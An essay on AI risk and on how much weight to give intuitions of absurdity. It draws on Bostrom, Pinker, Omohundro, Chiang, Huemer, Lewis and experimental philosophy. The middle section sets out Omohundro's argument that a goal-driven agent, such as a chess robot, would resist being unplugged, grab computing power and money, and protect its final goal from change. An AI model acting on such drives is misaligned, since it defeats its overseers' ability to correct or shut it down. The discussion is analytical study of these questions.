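Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who wrote about totalitarianism, and Benny Hill, a British comedian known for slapstick, seem to have had almost nothing in common. Bostrom argues that the gap looks so large because people judge it against the differences among humans. He says their brains would look much alike side by side, and a microscope would reveal the same layered cortex with the same types of neuron. In the space of all possible minds, he says, human minds form a tight cluster in which Arendt and Hill are close neighbours.

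If human minds occupy a small cluster within the range of possible minds, even wide experience of people is a poor guide to what minds in general can want. Someone who says "no intelligent being would care only about that" may have known hundreds of intelligent beings, but all of them were human.

Bostrom thinks an artificial agent could be even less like us than an alien. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, and a social one might care about its reputation. An artificial agent need not care about any of these for their own sake.

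The brain comparison is weaker than it may seem because differences that look small can have large effects on how a brain works, as Bostrom partly concedes in a footnote. There is also no agreed way to measure distance in a space of possible minds, so how close Arendt and Hill are depends on which features one compares. Finally, the argument concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Engineers do not pick minds at random from that space, and a language model trained on human writing might be much closer to the human cluster than most possible minds are. The argument therefore counts more against the impression that a paperclip maximizer could not exist than against the impression that nobody will build one.

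### Seeing too little in a machine

In 1989, an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. "Ridiculous!" he replied, adding that no machine would ever beat him. In February 1996 he played Deep Blue, and in the first game the computer offered a pawn for a long-term advantage. He later called this "a wonderful and extremely human move", and wrote that he had believed computers could not see such consequences. He lost that game but won the match, then lost the rematch the following year.

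*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* uses Kasparov to illustrate mechanomorphism, the error of thinking about an AI system as if it were a "mere machine". The supplement's guess is that he expected the computer to play like a person without intuition. A human player who lost all feeling for weak pawns, and all love of the game, would play badly. Deep Blue had neither, and it scored positions by fairly crude rules, but it searched so many positions that the long-term effects Kasparov sensed influenced its choices anyway. On this account, Kasparov was also starting from a human mind, and he wrongly assumed that a mind with parts missing must fail as a damaged human one would.

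This is a single case, memorable because Kasparov was wrong. He was also right that a feel for positions helps, since the best modern programs combine search with a neural network that evaluates individual positions. But when he said "ridiculous", he was expressing an impression of absurdity, and although he was one of the best-informed people in the world about chess, his expertise was in how people play.

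The two errors can occur together. In the film *The Matrix*, as the supplement describes it, the machines are cold and logical, yet human emotion disgusts them, and disgust is itself an emotion. The supplement also rejects some arguments for its own conclusion. It says people who expect AI systems to turn on humanity because nobody paid them have assumed a human sense of grievance. People who expect a superintelligence to destroy the world without knowing that its operators wanted something else have imagined a machine as mindless as a runaway lawnmower. A system that predicts the world well would know what its operators meant, though it might not care.

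Psychologists who study animals have worried for more than a century about overestimating animals' mental abilities. Their best-known safeguard is Morgan's Canon, the rule not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013) argues that the rule does not protect against the opposite mistake, which he calls *anthropofabulation*. Anthropofabulation means defining a mental ability by human performance while exaggerating how well humans perform.

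His main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others perceive, want or believe. Sceptics such as the psychologist Daniel Povinelli require an animal to reason abstractly about unobservable mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli has conceded that humans don't rely on that ability in most everyday dealings with one another. The sceptics therefore hold chimpanzees to a standard that people meet only some of the time.

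Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds the same bias in criticisms of deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI. Some critics say these networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, learned from over 160,000 recorded human games and then from more than 100 million games against versions of itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than we usually assume. Critics also object that nobody can see how a network reaches its decisions, and he answers that human decisions are opaque too. He does not claim that networks and people think alike, and he leaves open whether networks can learn to distinguish causes from correlations.

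Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the wider fault, *anthropocentric bias*, and describe two forms of it in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. The term roughly means judging a language model by human standards without a good reason, and refusing to consider that it might have a real ability that differs from the human one.

The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. In one study, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

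The second form, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a system doesn't really have an ability if it solves the problem differently from people, however well it performs. Millière and Rathkopf compare two imaginary programs that add numbers. One looks up answers in a giant table and can't handle a sum that isn't there. The other has learned a general method, though not the one people use. Only the first lacks competence at addition, because it can't handle new cases, not because it is unlike a person.

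Millière and Rathkopf also warn against correcting one bias with the other. Researchers who fear being fooled by a chatbot can end up treating every failure as proof of incapacity and every success as a trick. Millière and Rathkopf recommend studying each ability empirically, using the human version as a first guide to what to look for and revising that guide as evidence comes in about how the model works.

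So expecting less of machines won't by itself make anyone's sense of what is absurd more accurate. A reader who has learned not to expect human feelings in a paperclip maximizer may then conclude that something without them couldn't plan well enough to be dangerous. Kasparov made roughly the same inference about chess.

### The charge that those who fear AI are projecting

Some critics say that predictions of AI catastrophe are themselves anthropomorphic. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that such stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate, and that an intelligent system need not have anything similar. In a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power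 of Ideas*, he added that human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", and that this is an accident of our ancestry.

Much of Pinker's argument agrees with Bostrom. His premise that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is close to the orthogonality thesis. His objection is a good one against people who fear a superintelligence because powerful men tend to be cruel. But in 2015 he also found it telling that few people who worry about AI imagine it developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. He may have meant this only as a jab at his opponents, but as a forecast it would still model AI on humans, with women in place of men.

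The main reply is that an agent could resist control or gather resources without wanting power for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had been making this argument since 2008. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason not to steal them. Omohundro does not attribute fear, pride or rivalry to the robot.

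Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls that listeners accused him of anthropomorphizing, or of having an insufficiently "feminine" view of intelligence. He answered that the logic applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and bacteria, and that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. Online readers have made the same reply to Pinker. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an Alignment Forum discussion, commenters who admire Pinker's books complain that he has overlooked instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same means.

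The chess robot example makes it easy to miss the argument's conditions. An ordinary chess program does not resist being switched off, because its model of the world covers only the board. To resist, Omohundro's robot needs a goal that extends beyond the current game, a model that includes its own power supply, and some way of protecting that supply. He also says agents will tend to act on the drives "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Pinker thinks engineers would install safeguards and test them at every stage, as they do with cars and table saws. This disagreement is about engineering and does not depend on whether either side is projecting human traits onto machines.

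Omohundro sometimes compared his agents to people. In 2013 he wrote that his robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", and went on to cite estimates of how common sociopaths are. Readers who suspected him of projection could reasonably have pointed to that sentence, but his reasoning about the power supply doesn't depend on it. One way to test any such argument is to remove the human comparison and check whether the conclusion still follows. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for a similar reason, since it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. Most people have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because not doing so would interfere with other things they want.

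The two ways of reasoning also lead to different predictions. Someone who imagines being the machine will expect it to want to keep existing, as most people do. Bostrom reasons from the machine's goal and concludes that a software agent that can copy itself might have little reason to preserve any particular copy. It would have more reason to keep its final goal unchanged, since a later version with a different goal would no longer pursue the current one.

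The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different charge of projection in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that the scenario "sounds absurd to most people". He argued that so many technologists take it seriously because they run companies that pursue growth regardless of the consequences, and have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

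The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that two things resembling each other is no evidence that one of them is unreal. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one. He also showed how easily anyone can invent a charge of projection, using the example that physicists might believe in black holes because star physicists suck up resources that should go to the humanities. He pointed out that the worry about AI began with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, not with Silicon Valley billionaires.

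Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism. Another noted that Alexander never explains in his reply why an AI system *would* behave as people fear. Both criticisms seem fair, but Chiang did make one claim about AI itself. He found it odd that machines that could solve problems beyond any human would be unable to step back and ask whether their course of action was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. That expectation is based on human adults, and Chiang himself described an exception when he argued that corporations fail to step back even though the people who run them can. Alexander also uses corporations as an example. Facebook's employees know that users value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If Chiang is right about corporations, the strawberry machine is somewhat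 less absurd.

### When both sides rely on human analogies

If Chiang is right about the technologists, and they would fear a ruthless superintelligence whether or not one was likely, their fear has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for an outsider. The same is true of a sceptic's ridicule if he finds the paperclip maximizer ridiculous only because making paperclips would bore him. Showing that either side is anthropomorphizing does not make such a machine more or less likely. It also does not affect an argument like Omohundro's, which a person can check without knowing who finds it persuasive.

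Human analogies can still be informative when someone can name the cause that the person and the agent share. People plan around obstacles because they have aims and can foresee what will block them, and anything that chooses actions using a good enough model of the world has those features too. However, people get bored because of how human brains work, and a designer could leave boredom out. Someone who imagines being the agent may therefore predict fairly well how it would pursue its goals, but much less well what those goals are or when it would be satisfied.

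## Why philosophers give intuitions weight

Flaws in how people imagine other minds are a reason to give less weight to the impression that a claim is absurd, but many philosophers would object to giving it none. They think all reasoning starts from how things seem, so anyone who discarded every judgement not supported by an argument would have nothing left to reason with. Michael Huemer defends a general form of this view, *phenomenal conservatism*. According to his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Phenomenal Conservatism*, if something seems true to a person, they have at least some justification for believing it, unless they have a defeater, which is a reason that removes or weakens that justification.

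Huemer thinks intuitions support beliefs in the same way that perceptions and memories do. It seems to him, for example, that there is a squirrel outside his window, that he remembers eating a tomatillo cake, and that nothing can be completely blue and red at once. He calls only the last of these an intuition. On this view, if it seems to someone that no superintelligence would devote itself to paperclips, that person has some reason to believe it.

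A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that what seems true is false. A stick half under water looks bent, but the fact that it feels straight is evidence that it isn't. An *undercutting* defeater is evidence that the appearance is a poor guide to the truth. If red lamps are shining on a table, its red look is little evidence of its colour, though it may be red anyway. A working machine with a foolish goal would rebut the impression that no capable agent could have one. Learning that the goal seems unlikely only because a human would find it boring would undercut the impression. Someone with only the undercutting defeater should return to the probability they would have given without the impression.

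Huemer argues that people who reject his principle undermine their own position. He says that every belief that might plausibly be justified rests on how something seems, including the belief that seemings justify nothing. Laurence BonJour replies that a critic needs only *some* seemings to provide justification. A critic could therefore trust eyesight and arithmetic while giving no weight to first impressions of unfamiliar minds.

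BonJour also thinks a person needs some reason to believe their impressions are reliable. The likelihood ratio may seem to support him, since it depends on how reliable an impression is. Huemer replies that any evidence of reliability would itself need evidence of reliability, and so on without end. A reasonable compromise is to give an untested impression some weight and revise that weight once we know its track record.

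Some critics think Huemer's principle counts too many beliefs as justified. Peter Markie imagines a man who looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, has the impression that it was planted on April 24, 1914. Huemer accepts that the man would have some justification for believing this if he had no defeater, but points out that any normal adult has one, because people can't tell a planting date by looking. An impression about a superintelligence may have a similar defeater, since nobody has been able to learn from experience how such agents behave.

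Huemer also warns that intuitions about a strange scenario are especially likely to mislead when we never meet it in ordinary life, it superficially resembles one we know well, and the right answer differs between the two. He uses this to defend his principle against examples of imaginary religious fanatics, but it also applies to the paperclip maximizer. Nobody has met one, and it resembles the familiar figure of a clever person with an absurd obsession, who usually gets tired or runs out of money. People disagree about whether the right prediction differs for the maximizer, so the warning is a reason for caution but doesn't settle the matter.

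In *Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, Michael Tooley objects that Huemer's principle would justify belief in other possible worlds as concrete places, provided they seemed to someone to exist. Such worlds seemed real to David Lewis but incredible to most of his colleagues. The principle gives both sides some initial justification, but they need something else to decide which side should change its view.

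### Moore's answer to the sceptic

The philosopher G. E. Moore faced a similar conflict between an argument and something that seemed obvious. His lecture *Four Forms of Scepticism* discusses an argument by Bertrand Russell implying that Moore did not know for certain that he was holding a pencil. Moore identified four assumptions behind the argument and replied that he was more certain about the pencil than about any one of them, let alone all four. He therefore rejected the argument.

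Probability theory shows what this reply commits a person to. The logicians Adams and Levine (1975) define the *uncertainty* of a statement as the probability that it is false. They state a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

uncertainty of conclusion ≤ uncertainty of premise 1 + … + uncertainty of premise *n*

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The conclusion of a valid argument can therefore be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of at least one false premise can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

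Suppose someone is 99% sure that the conclusion of a valid four-premise argument is false. Their doubts about the premises must then add up to at least 99 percentage points. Divided equally, that is 24.75 points per premise. If they doubt one premise less, they must doubt another more, so they must give at least one premise a probability of about 75% or less.

Even this is a lenient limit, because it allows for the possibility that no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, the probability that all four are true is the product of their probabilities. For that product to be 1%, the person must give at least one premise a probability of about 32% or less.

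| Number of premises | Highest possible probability of the least trusted premise | The same, if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 75% | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 63% |
| 20 | 95% | 79% |

The table assumes that the listener is 99% sure the conclusion is false. Rejecting the conclusion of a long argument may therefore require only mild doubt about each step, which is one reason to distrust long arguments. Few arguments in conversation are strictly valid, so a listener may instead doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises. The theorem still applies if the argument includes the extra premise "if all these things are true, the conclusion is true".

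When an argument's conclusion seems absurd, someone may be convinced that a premise is false without knowing which one. Zeno argued that a runner can never finish a race, because he must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on without end. His listeners had seen runners finish races, so they could safely conclude that he had made a mistake, though few could have identified it. The usual modern answer is that infinitely many stretches of time can add up to a finite one, as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1.

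Lewis recommended the same response to proofs that motion, time or consciousness is unreal. In a passage reprinted by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2024), he writes that a person who can't find the flaw in such a proof should still conclude that it has one. He thought it "ever so much more likely" that a philosophical argument had gone wrong than that any of these conclusions was true.

But the theorem also constrains people who accept the premises. Someone who gives each of four premises a probability of 95% must give the conclusion at least 80%. If they also give the conclusion 1%, they must revise some of these probabilities, but the theorem doesn't determine whether they should doubt the premises or accept the conclusion. Thomas Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when people may justifiably resist an argument in which they can find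 no fault, and when doing so is simply dogmatic. He defends keeping judgements about particular cases, such as Moore's belief about his pencil, when they conflict with general principles, such as the sceptic's principles about what knowledge requires.

Susanna Rinard disagrees in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*. She argues that most people accept that science can overturn common sense, but scientific arguments depend on philosophical assumptions, such as assumptions about when evidence supports a theory. If such an argument succeeds, its philosophical assumptions must deserve more confidence than the common-sense belief it overturns. A purely philosophical argument could then succeed too, if its premises deserved as much confidence as those assumptions. In *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, Pickavance (2011) argues on other grounds that Kelly's criticism of the sceptic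 fails.

The history of astronomy shows how Moore's reply can go wrong. In 1600, a man standing in a field might have said he was more certain that the ground was still than of any premise in Copernicus's argument. He had as much experience of the ground as Moore had of pencils, but he wrongly assumed that he would feel the Earth moving. Because he would move with it, he would feel the same whether or not it moved.

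Someone who uses Moore's reply against the paperclip maximizer therefore has to explain why they are 99% sure. Moore had seen and handled pencils all his life, but nobody has observed a superintelligence in this situation. The claim "No superintelligence would do that" must rest on a generalisation from other agents, even though it sounds like a judgement about a particular case, so Kelly's preference for particular judgements gives it little support. A listener could have good reasons for being 99% sure, but the fact that the scenario sounds absurd is not enough.

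### Lewis and the incredulous stare

Lewis accepted some conclusions that clashed with common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* explains that he believed in concrete possible worlds and held that something is possible if and only if it is true at one of them. Donkeys could have talked, so on his view there is a world where some do, and those donkeys are as real as the ones here. He thought our world is "actual" only in the sense that we live in it, and that we can't visit the others or receive signals from them.

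Many philosophers responded to this theory with what Lewis called an "incredulous stare". In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he admitted that the theory disagreed to an extreme extent with common sense about what exists. He thought he had answered the arguments against it, but he considered the stares unanswerable, though inconclusive. He treated the conflict as a serious disadvantage that the theory's benefits could outweigh.

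The main benefit of Lewis's theory was a single account of many things philosophers want to explain, including possibility, "what if" statements, properties and the content of beliefs. Bricker (2014), in *Lewis's On the Plurality of Worlds*, describes Lewis's case as an extensive cost-benefit analysis, which concluded that rival theories with the same benefits had worse drawbacks. Lewis also tried to show that his own theory's drawbacks were smaller than they looked. According to Oberlin College's *Modal Realism*, he distinguished believing in new kinds of things from believing in more things of a familiar kind. He argued that everyone already believes in one concrete world, so his theory adds only more worlds of the same kind.

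Few philosophers accepted these terms. Bricker points out that Lewis assumed a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true. Lewis noted this assumption but never questioned it. Without that assumption, his theory might be very useful and still false.

Lewis's treatment of the incredulous stare can look inconsistent with his confidence that any proof against motion must contain a mistake. Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence* quotes him as writing that it isn't philosophy's business "either to undermine or justify these preexisting opinions to any great extent". Yet Lewis asked readers to believe that some other worlds contain talking donkeys. He could reply that he weighed the drawbacks in both cases, and that denying motion is a far greater drawback than adding other worlds. But he also advised philosophers never to propose a theory they couldn't believe in their most commonsensical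 moments, and that limit varies from person to person.

His approach fits Bayesian updating fairly well. If an impression of absurdity has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, it divides the odds of the claim by nine, and independent evidence with a ratio of 9 in the claim's favour would cancel it. Someone who calls the paperclip maximizer absurd may therefore be reporting relevant evidence without refuting the idea. A defender of the idea still needs to outweigh that impression with other evidence, rather than just call it "inconclusive".

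### When every answer is bizarre

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that in some parts of philosophy every theory has the disadvantage of being counterintuitive. In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014), and later in his book *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), he argues that every well-developed theory of how minds fit into the world is bizarre, by which he means contrary to common sense. He considers materialism (everything is physical), dualism (minds are not physical), idealism (reality is fundamentally mental), and various compromises.

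Schwitzgebel argues elsewhere that materialism, which may sound like common sense to many scientists, implies that the United States is probably conscious. His reason is that the country as a whole processes information and responds to its surroundings in many of the ways that lead materialists to attribute consciousness to animals. A materialist can avoid this conclusion by adding conditions for consciousness, but Schwitzgebel thinks those conditions tend to have odd consequences too. A dualist has to decide which animals have immaterial minds, and it seems arbitrary to draw the line between two similar species but strange to include every worm.

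He suggests that common-sense ideas about the mind conflict with one another. If so, no consistent, detailed theory can keep all of them, and whichever theory is true will sound bizarre. He does not conclude that people should believe the strangest theory, or that any existing theory deserves much confidence.

Bizarreness can't help anyone choose between rival theories if each would sound equally bizarre whether or not it was true, because its likelihood ratio would be 1. But the theories may be bizarre to different degrees. A materialist could also deny that materialism implies that a nation is conscious, or deny that this implication is much of a problem. Schwitzgebel bases his conclusion on a survey of the theories that philosophers have developed so far, so someone could still develop a satisfactory theory that isn't bizarre.

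His argument doesn't automatically extend to unfamiliar agents. The claim that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer isn't bizarre, so the oddness of the claim that somebody will can still count as evidence against it. His argument fits better with the question of what an agent far more intelligent than any human would want, if one existed. It might obey its less intelligent makers indefinitely, discover what is good and devote itself to that, want nothing at all, or pursue some goal that nobody intended. Each possibility sounds odd to somebody. Anyone who dismisses only the last as absurd should check whether the one they prefer is absurd by the same standard.

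### Where reasons stop

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives another defence of judging things absurd. Alexander had mocked Neom, a Saudi development that was to include a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and, by his description, as long as Ireland. A reader objected that people shouldn't reject something just because it sounds absurd, especially a writer who takes AI risk seriously.

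Alexander replied that more careful arguments also rest on judgements of absurdity. Suppose he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The plan could still succeed if the Saudis could build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check their past projects, but he would then be assuming that they had not secretly developed miraculous construction methods. Any argument that they had not would depend on further assumptions. A person who questions every assumption never reaches a conclusion, so at some point everyone has to trust their own judgement.

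This is similar to Huemer's answer to BonJour, and it seems right that nobody can argue for every premise. But some premises are better places to stop than others. The assumption that there is no secret Saudi technology is well supported, because builders talk, contractors work in many countries, and anyone who could build that cheaply would have strong reasons to sell the method. Someone who stops at "a city like that is silly" has used much less of what they know. Alexander recognises the problem, since he thinks a man who immediately rejects evolution on the grounds that monkeys can't turn into people is doing something wrong.

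Alexander thinks writers can usually stop at the first assumption their readers share. He once looked for replies to a book defending extrasensory perception and found sceptics who only laughed at it, which didn't help someone trying to decide. His rule is good advice about how much to explain, but if everyone in a room finds the paperclip maximizer ridiculous, their agreement doesn't show that they have examined the idea enough.

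He offers a person thinking alone four suggestions, which he calls parts of "a mediocre answer". The most useful is to make predictions and keep score. A person is dismissing claims too soon if a third of the things they give a 1% chance happen. Under the logarithmic rule, their average penalty would be about 2.2 bits, more than twice the penalty for always saying 50%. This works well for budgets and elections, where results arrive regularly. But nobody can yet keep such a score for superintelligent agents, and a good record with construction projects may not carry over to them.

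He also recommends reconsidering when a trusted person asks you to and supplies the facts. This will catch many personal blind spots, but it will help less with errors that come from having a human mind, because the trusted person probably shares them. Similarly, Alexander notices that readers who already doubted Neom might treat his article as further evidence, when he was reacting to the same oddity they were.

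Another suggestion is to occasionally investigate a belief thoroughly even when you feel certain about it. If you choose the beliefs at random, the checks measure how often your certainty is mistaken, but you need many of them. Thirty checks without an error rule out an error rate above roughly 10% at 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. Few people will ever do that many alone, but Alexander hopes that if everybody does a few, somebody will catch the claims that people wrongly call absurd.

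Finally, Alexander suggests asking why a claim came to your attention. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, you can dismiss the idea. But suppose a newspaper that misprints one result in a thousand reports that number as the winner. You can then be about 99.9% sure of it, because a misprint would rarely produce that exact number. The Saudi government's announcement of Neom is much weaker evidence than the newspaper's report, because the government might have announced it whether or not anyone could build it. Alexander thinks a king with grand ambitions and frightened advisers would explain the announcement.

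He admits that this last step resembles explaining away an opponent's belief instead of answering it, a habit he dislikes. The step also works only against claims supported solely by someone's word. If the Saudi government published working plans, the king's personality would be very weak evidence of whether they were sound.

### Do philosophers rely on intuitions at all?

Everything so far assumes that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. Herman Cappelen denies this in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*. He complains that almost everyone who writes about philosophical method assumes it, and that none of them has given even a page of careful argument for it. He compares this to assuming, without checking, that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments.

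Cappelen studied how philosophers write and argue, and concluded that they don't use words such as "intuitive" to name a source of evidence. He then searched famous thought experiments for signs of intuitive judgement, such as a special feeling, reliance only on an understanding of the concepts, or the ability to justify other claims without itself needing justification. He found no evidence of any of these. If he is right, philosophers who try to "explain away" intuitions are wasting their time.

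He thinks philosophers draw instead on *tacit knowledge*, which a person has without being able to recall all of it. You know that more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, even if you have never considered the question. Similarly, readers of Saul Kripke can tell that a man who knows only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman when he uses the name. They know a great deal about how people use names, and with effort they can recover some of the reasons for their judgment.

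In *Intuitive Evidence and Experimental Philosophy*, Ichikawa (2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a chess example. Bullwinkle knows the rules and can see the whole board, but he hasn't noticed that White can give checkmate on the next move. He already has conclusive evidence that White can win. If he later becomes a better player and sees the winning move at once, he is responding better to the evidence he already had, and his new intuition doesn't add to it.

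Brian Weatherson (2014), in *Centrality and Marginalisation*, accepts much of this but thinks Cappelen goes too far. He argues that people also acquire skills they can't easily put into words, and that these skills often show in fast judgements. He cites a fire commander who ordered his crew out of a burning kitchen without knowing why, just before the floor collapsed. The commander realised only later that the fire had been unusually quiet and his ears unusually hot. Weatherson thinks such judgements can be reliable enough to provide an independent check on a theory.

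Cappelen replies that speed plays no role in philosophical argument. He says Kripke thought hard about his examples and expected his readers to do the same, and that philosophers can think about a case for as long as they like. That may be true of a seminar, but it doesn't answer Weatherson's point about the kitchen fire, where the commander's quick judgement was the best evidence the crew had.

On either account, a judgement is only as good as the knowledge or skill behind it. The commander had learned from earlier fires, and an engineer who calls the paperclip maximizer absurd may also be drawing on something she has learned, perhaps that complicated machines usually break down long before they do anything ambitious. If she gives that reason, other people can ask whether a self-repairing machine would break down too.

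## Whether intuitions can be checked against known answers

If a quick judgement is only as good as the knowledge or skill behind it, people can assess it by comparing many judgements of that kind with answers learned by other means. Cummins (1998) argued in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* that philosophers can't usefully check their intuitions this way.

Cummins compared checking intuitions to calibrating a telescope. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins thought the proper reply was to point it at things whose size, shape and colour people already knew, and see what distortions it introduced. An observer who has done this has some reason to trust the telescope about things nobody can inspect up close.

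To calibrate intuitions, philosophers would need correct answers to compare them with. Irikefe (2024), in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, lists Cummins's conditions for those answers. They can't come from intuition, because that would use intuition to check intuition, or from another unchecked source, such as the intuitions of experts. Questions on which everyone already agrees are no use either, because nobody would fail the test.

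Cummins thought the only remaining way to check philosophical intuitions was against a fully developed theory of the subject, accepted for virtues such as simplicity. But someone with a complete theory of knowledge could use it to answer any question about knowledge, and wouldn't need intuitions. Without such a theory, the intuitions remain untested. He concluded that philosophical intuition is "epistemologically useless, since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed". He also suspected that intuitions come from unspoken theories that are probably wrong.

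The dilemma is less serious for predictions, because people can often get the answer later. A nurse may suspect that an infant has an infection hours before the blood test results arrive. After a few hundred infants, the results show how often her suspicions are right, and her next suspicion is still useful because it comes before the test result. Events could in principle test impressions about superintelligence in the same way, but none have yet.

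Irikefe's main objection is that sight would fail Cummins's test too. An ophthalmologist checks a patient's eyes with a chart, but she has to see the chart herself. If a colleague has tested her eyes, somebody must have tested the colleague's. Touch and hearing can confirm what people see, but nobody has calibrated those senses without relying on some sense. Memory has the same problem. A diary can confirm its owner's memory of last March only if she remembers what the words mean. Even Galileo's test depended on people seeing earthly objects correctly.

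A standard that rules out sight and memory is too strict, but sight still has an advantage over many philosophical intuitions. Someone who misjudges a staircase is likely to fall. In a 2023 paper that Irikefe discusses, the philosopher Avner Baz says that people who misperceive something may bump their heads against reality, whereas a theorist who misjudges a thought experiment risks bumping only against "the philosophical consensus".

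Irikefe replies that having something at stake can make judgements worse. In 2017, researchers showed nearly 700 American adults photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the half-empty photograph of Trump's inauguration, compared with 3 per cent of non-voters. This shows that people can ignore feedback, but they could still have checked the answer by counting the people in each photograph.

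He also cites a 2015 study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, which found that people who approved of pushing a stranger off a footbridge to save several others were somewhat more lenient about misconduct such as padding an expense account (a correlation of 0.25). This connects answers to the thought experiment with everyday attitudes, but it can't show whether those answers are correct.

Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues proposed a more practical standard in 2012, *extrapolative calibration*. It requires a good record on part of a subject and an explanation, based on how the instrument works, of why it should also be accurate on the rest. Galileo's telescope needed both. In a passage Irikefe quotes, Edouard Machery points out that Galileo had tested it on objects such as towers, but not on lunar mountains. Opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this lack of testing, since the telescope might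 have worked on Earth but misled people about the heavens. People who are good at predicting other people have likewise not been tested on predicting a superintelligence.

### Surveys of philosophical intuitions

Since around 2000, experimental philosophers have asked the public about philosophers' thought experiments. They usually can't check whether the answers are true, but they can check whether people agree. If two groups give opposite answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, unless they understood the question differently.

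Much of this work concerns Gettier cases, which test the idea that knowledge is simply justified true belief. In one, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, hasn't come home, so he phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones. He concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a different woman, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. Paul's belief is true and he had good reason for it, but most philosophers say he didn't *know* that she was in hospital.

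In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested a similar story on American students. Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has owned a Buick for years. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three quarters of the students with Western backgrounds said that Bob only believed she drove an American car. More than half of those with East Asian backgrounds said he really knew it, as did about 60% of those with backgrounds in the Indian subcontinent. Many philosophers found this alarming because they had treated the standard answer as obvious. But the two non-Western groups had only 23 students each.

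Several later teams found no such difference. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues gave eight Gettier-type stories to people from five ethnic groups. About two thirds of the answers denied knowledge, and neither ethnicity nor gender made a significant difference. Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan repeated the car study in 2015 and also found no cultural difference. Machery and colleagues then tried the hospital story in several countries. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* (Hawke and Schoonen, 2020) reports that 86% of Americans, 95% of Brazilians, 88% of Indians and 91% of Japanese gave the philosophers' answer. In a larger study of more than 2,000 people in 23 countries, the figures ranged from 70% to 90%.

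The evidence about some other intuitions is less clear. Saul Kripke imagined that the logician Kurt Gödel had stolen his most famous proof from a man called Schmidt. If someone who knows Gödel only as the author of that proof uses the name "Gödel", are they referring to Gödel or to Schmidt? In 2004, Machery and colleagues found that 56.5% of Western participants gave Kripke's answer, Gödel, compared with 31.5% of Chinese participants. Izumi and colleagues later noticed that some follow-up studies had used ambiguous noun phrases in Chinese and Japanese. In their own Japanese study, 31% chose Gödel with the ambiguous wording and 50% with a clearer wording. Irikefe concludes that nobody has replicated the original finding, but Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, thinks later studies confirm it.

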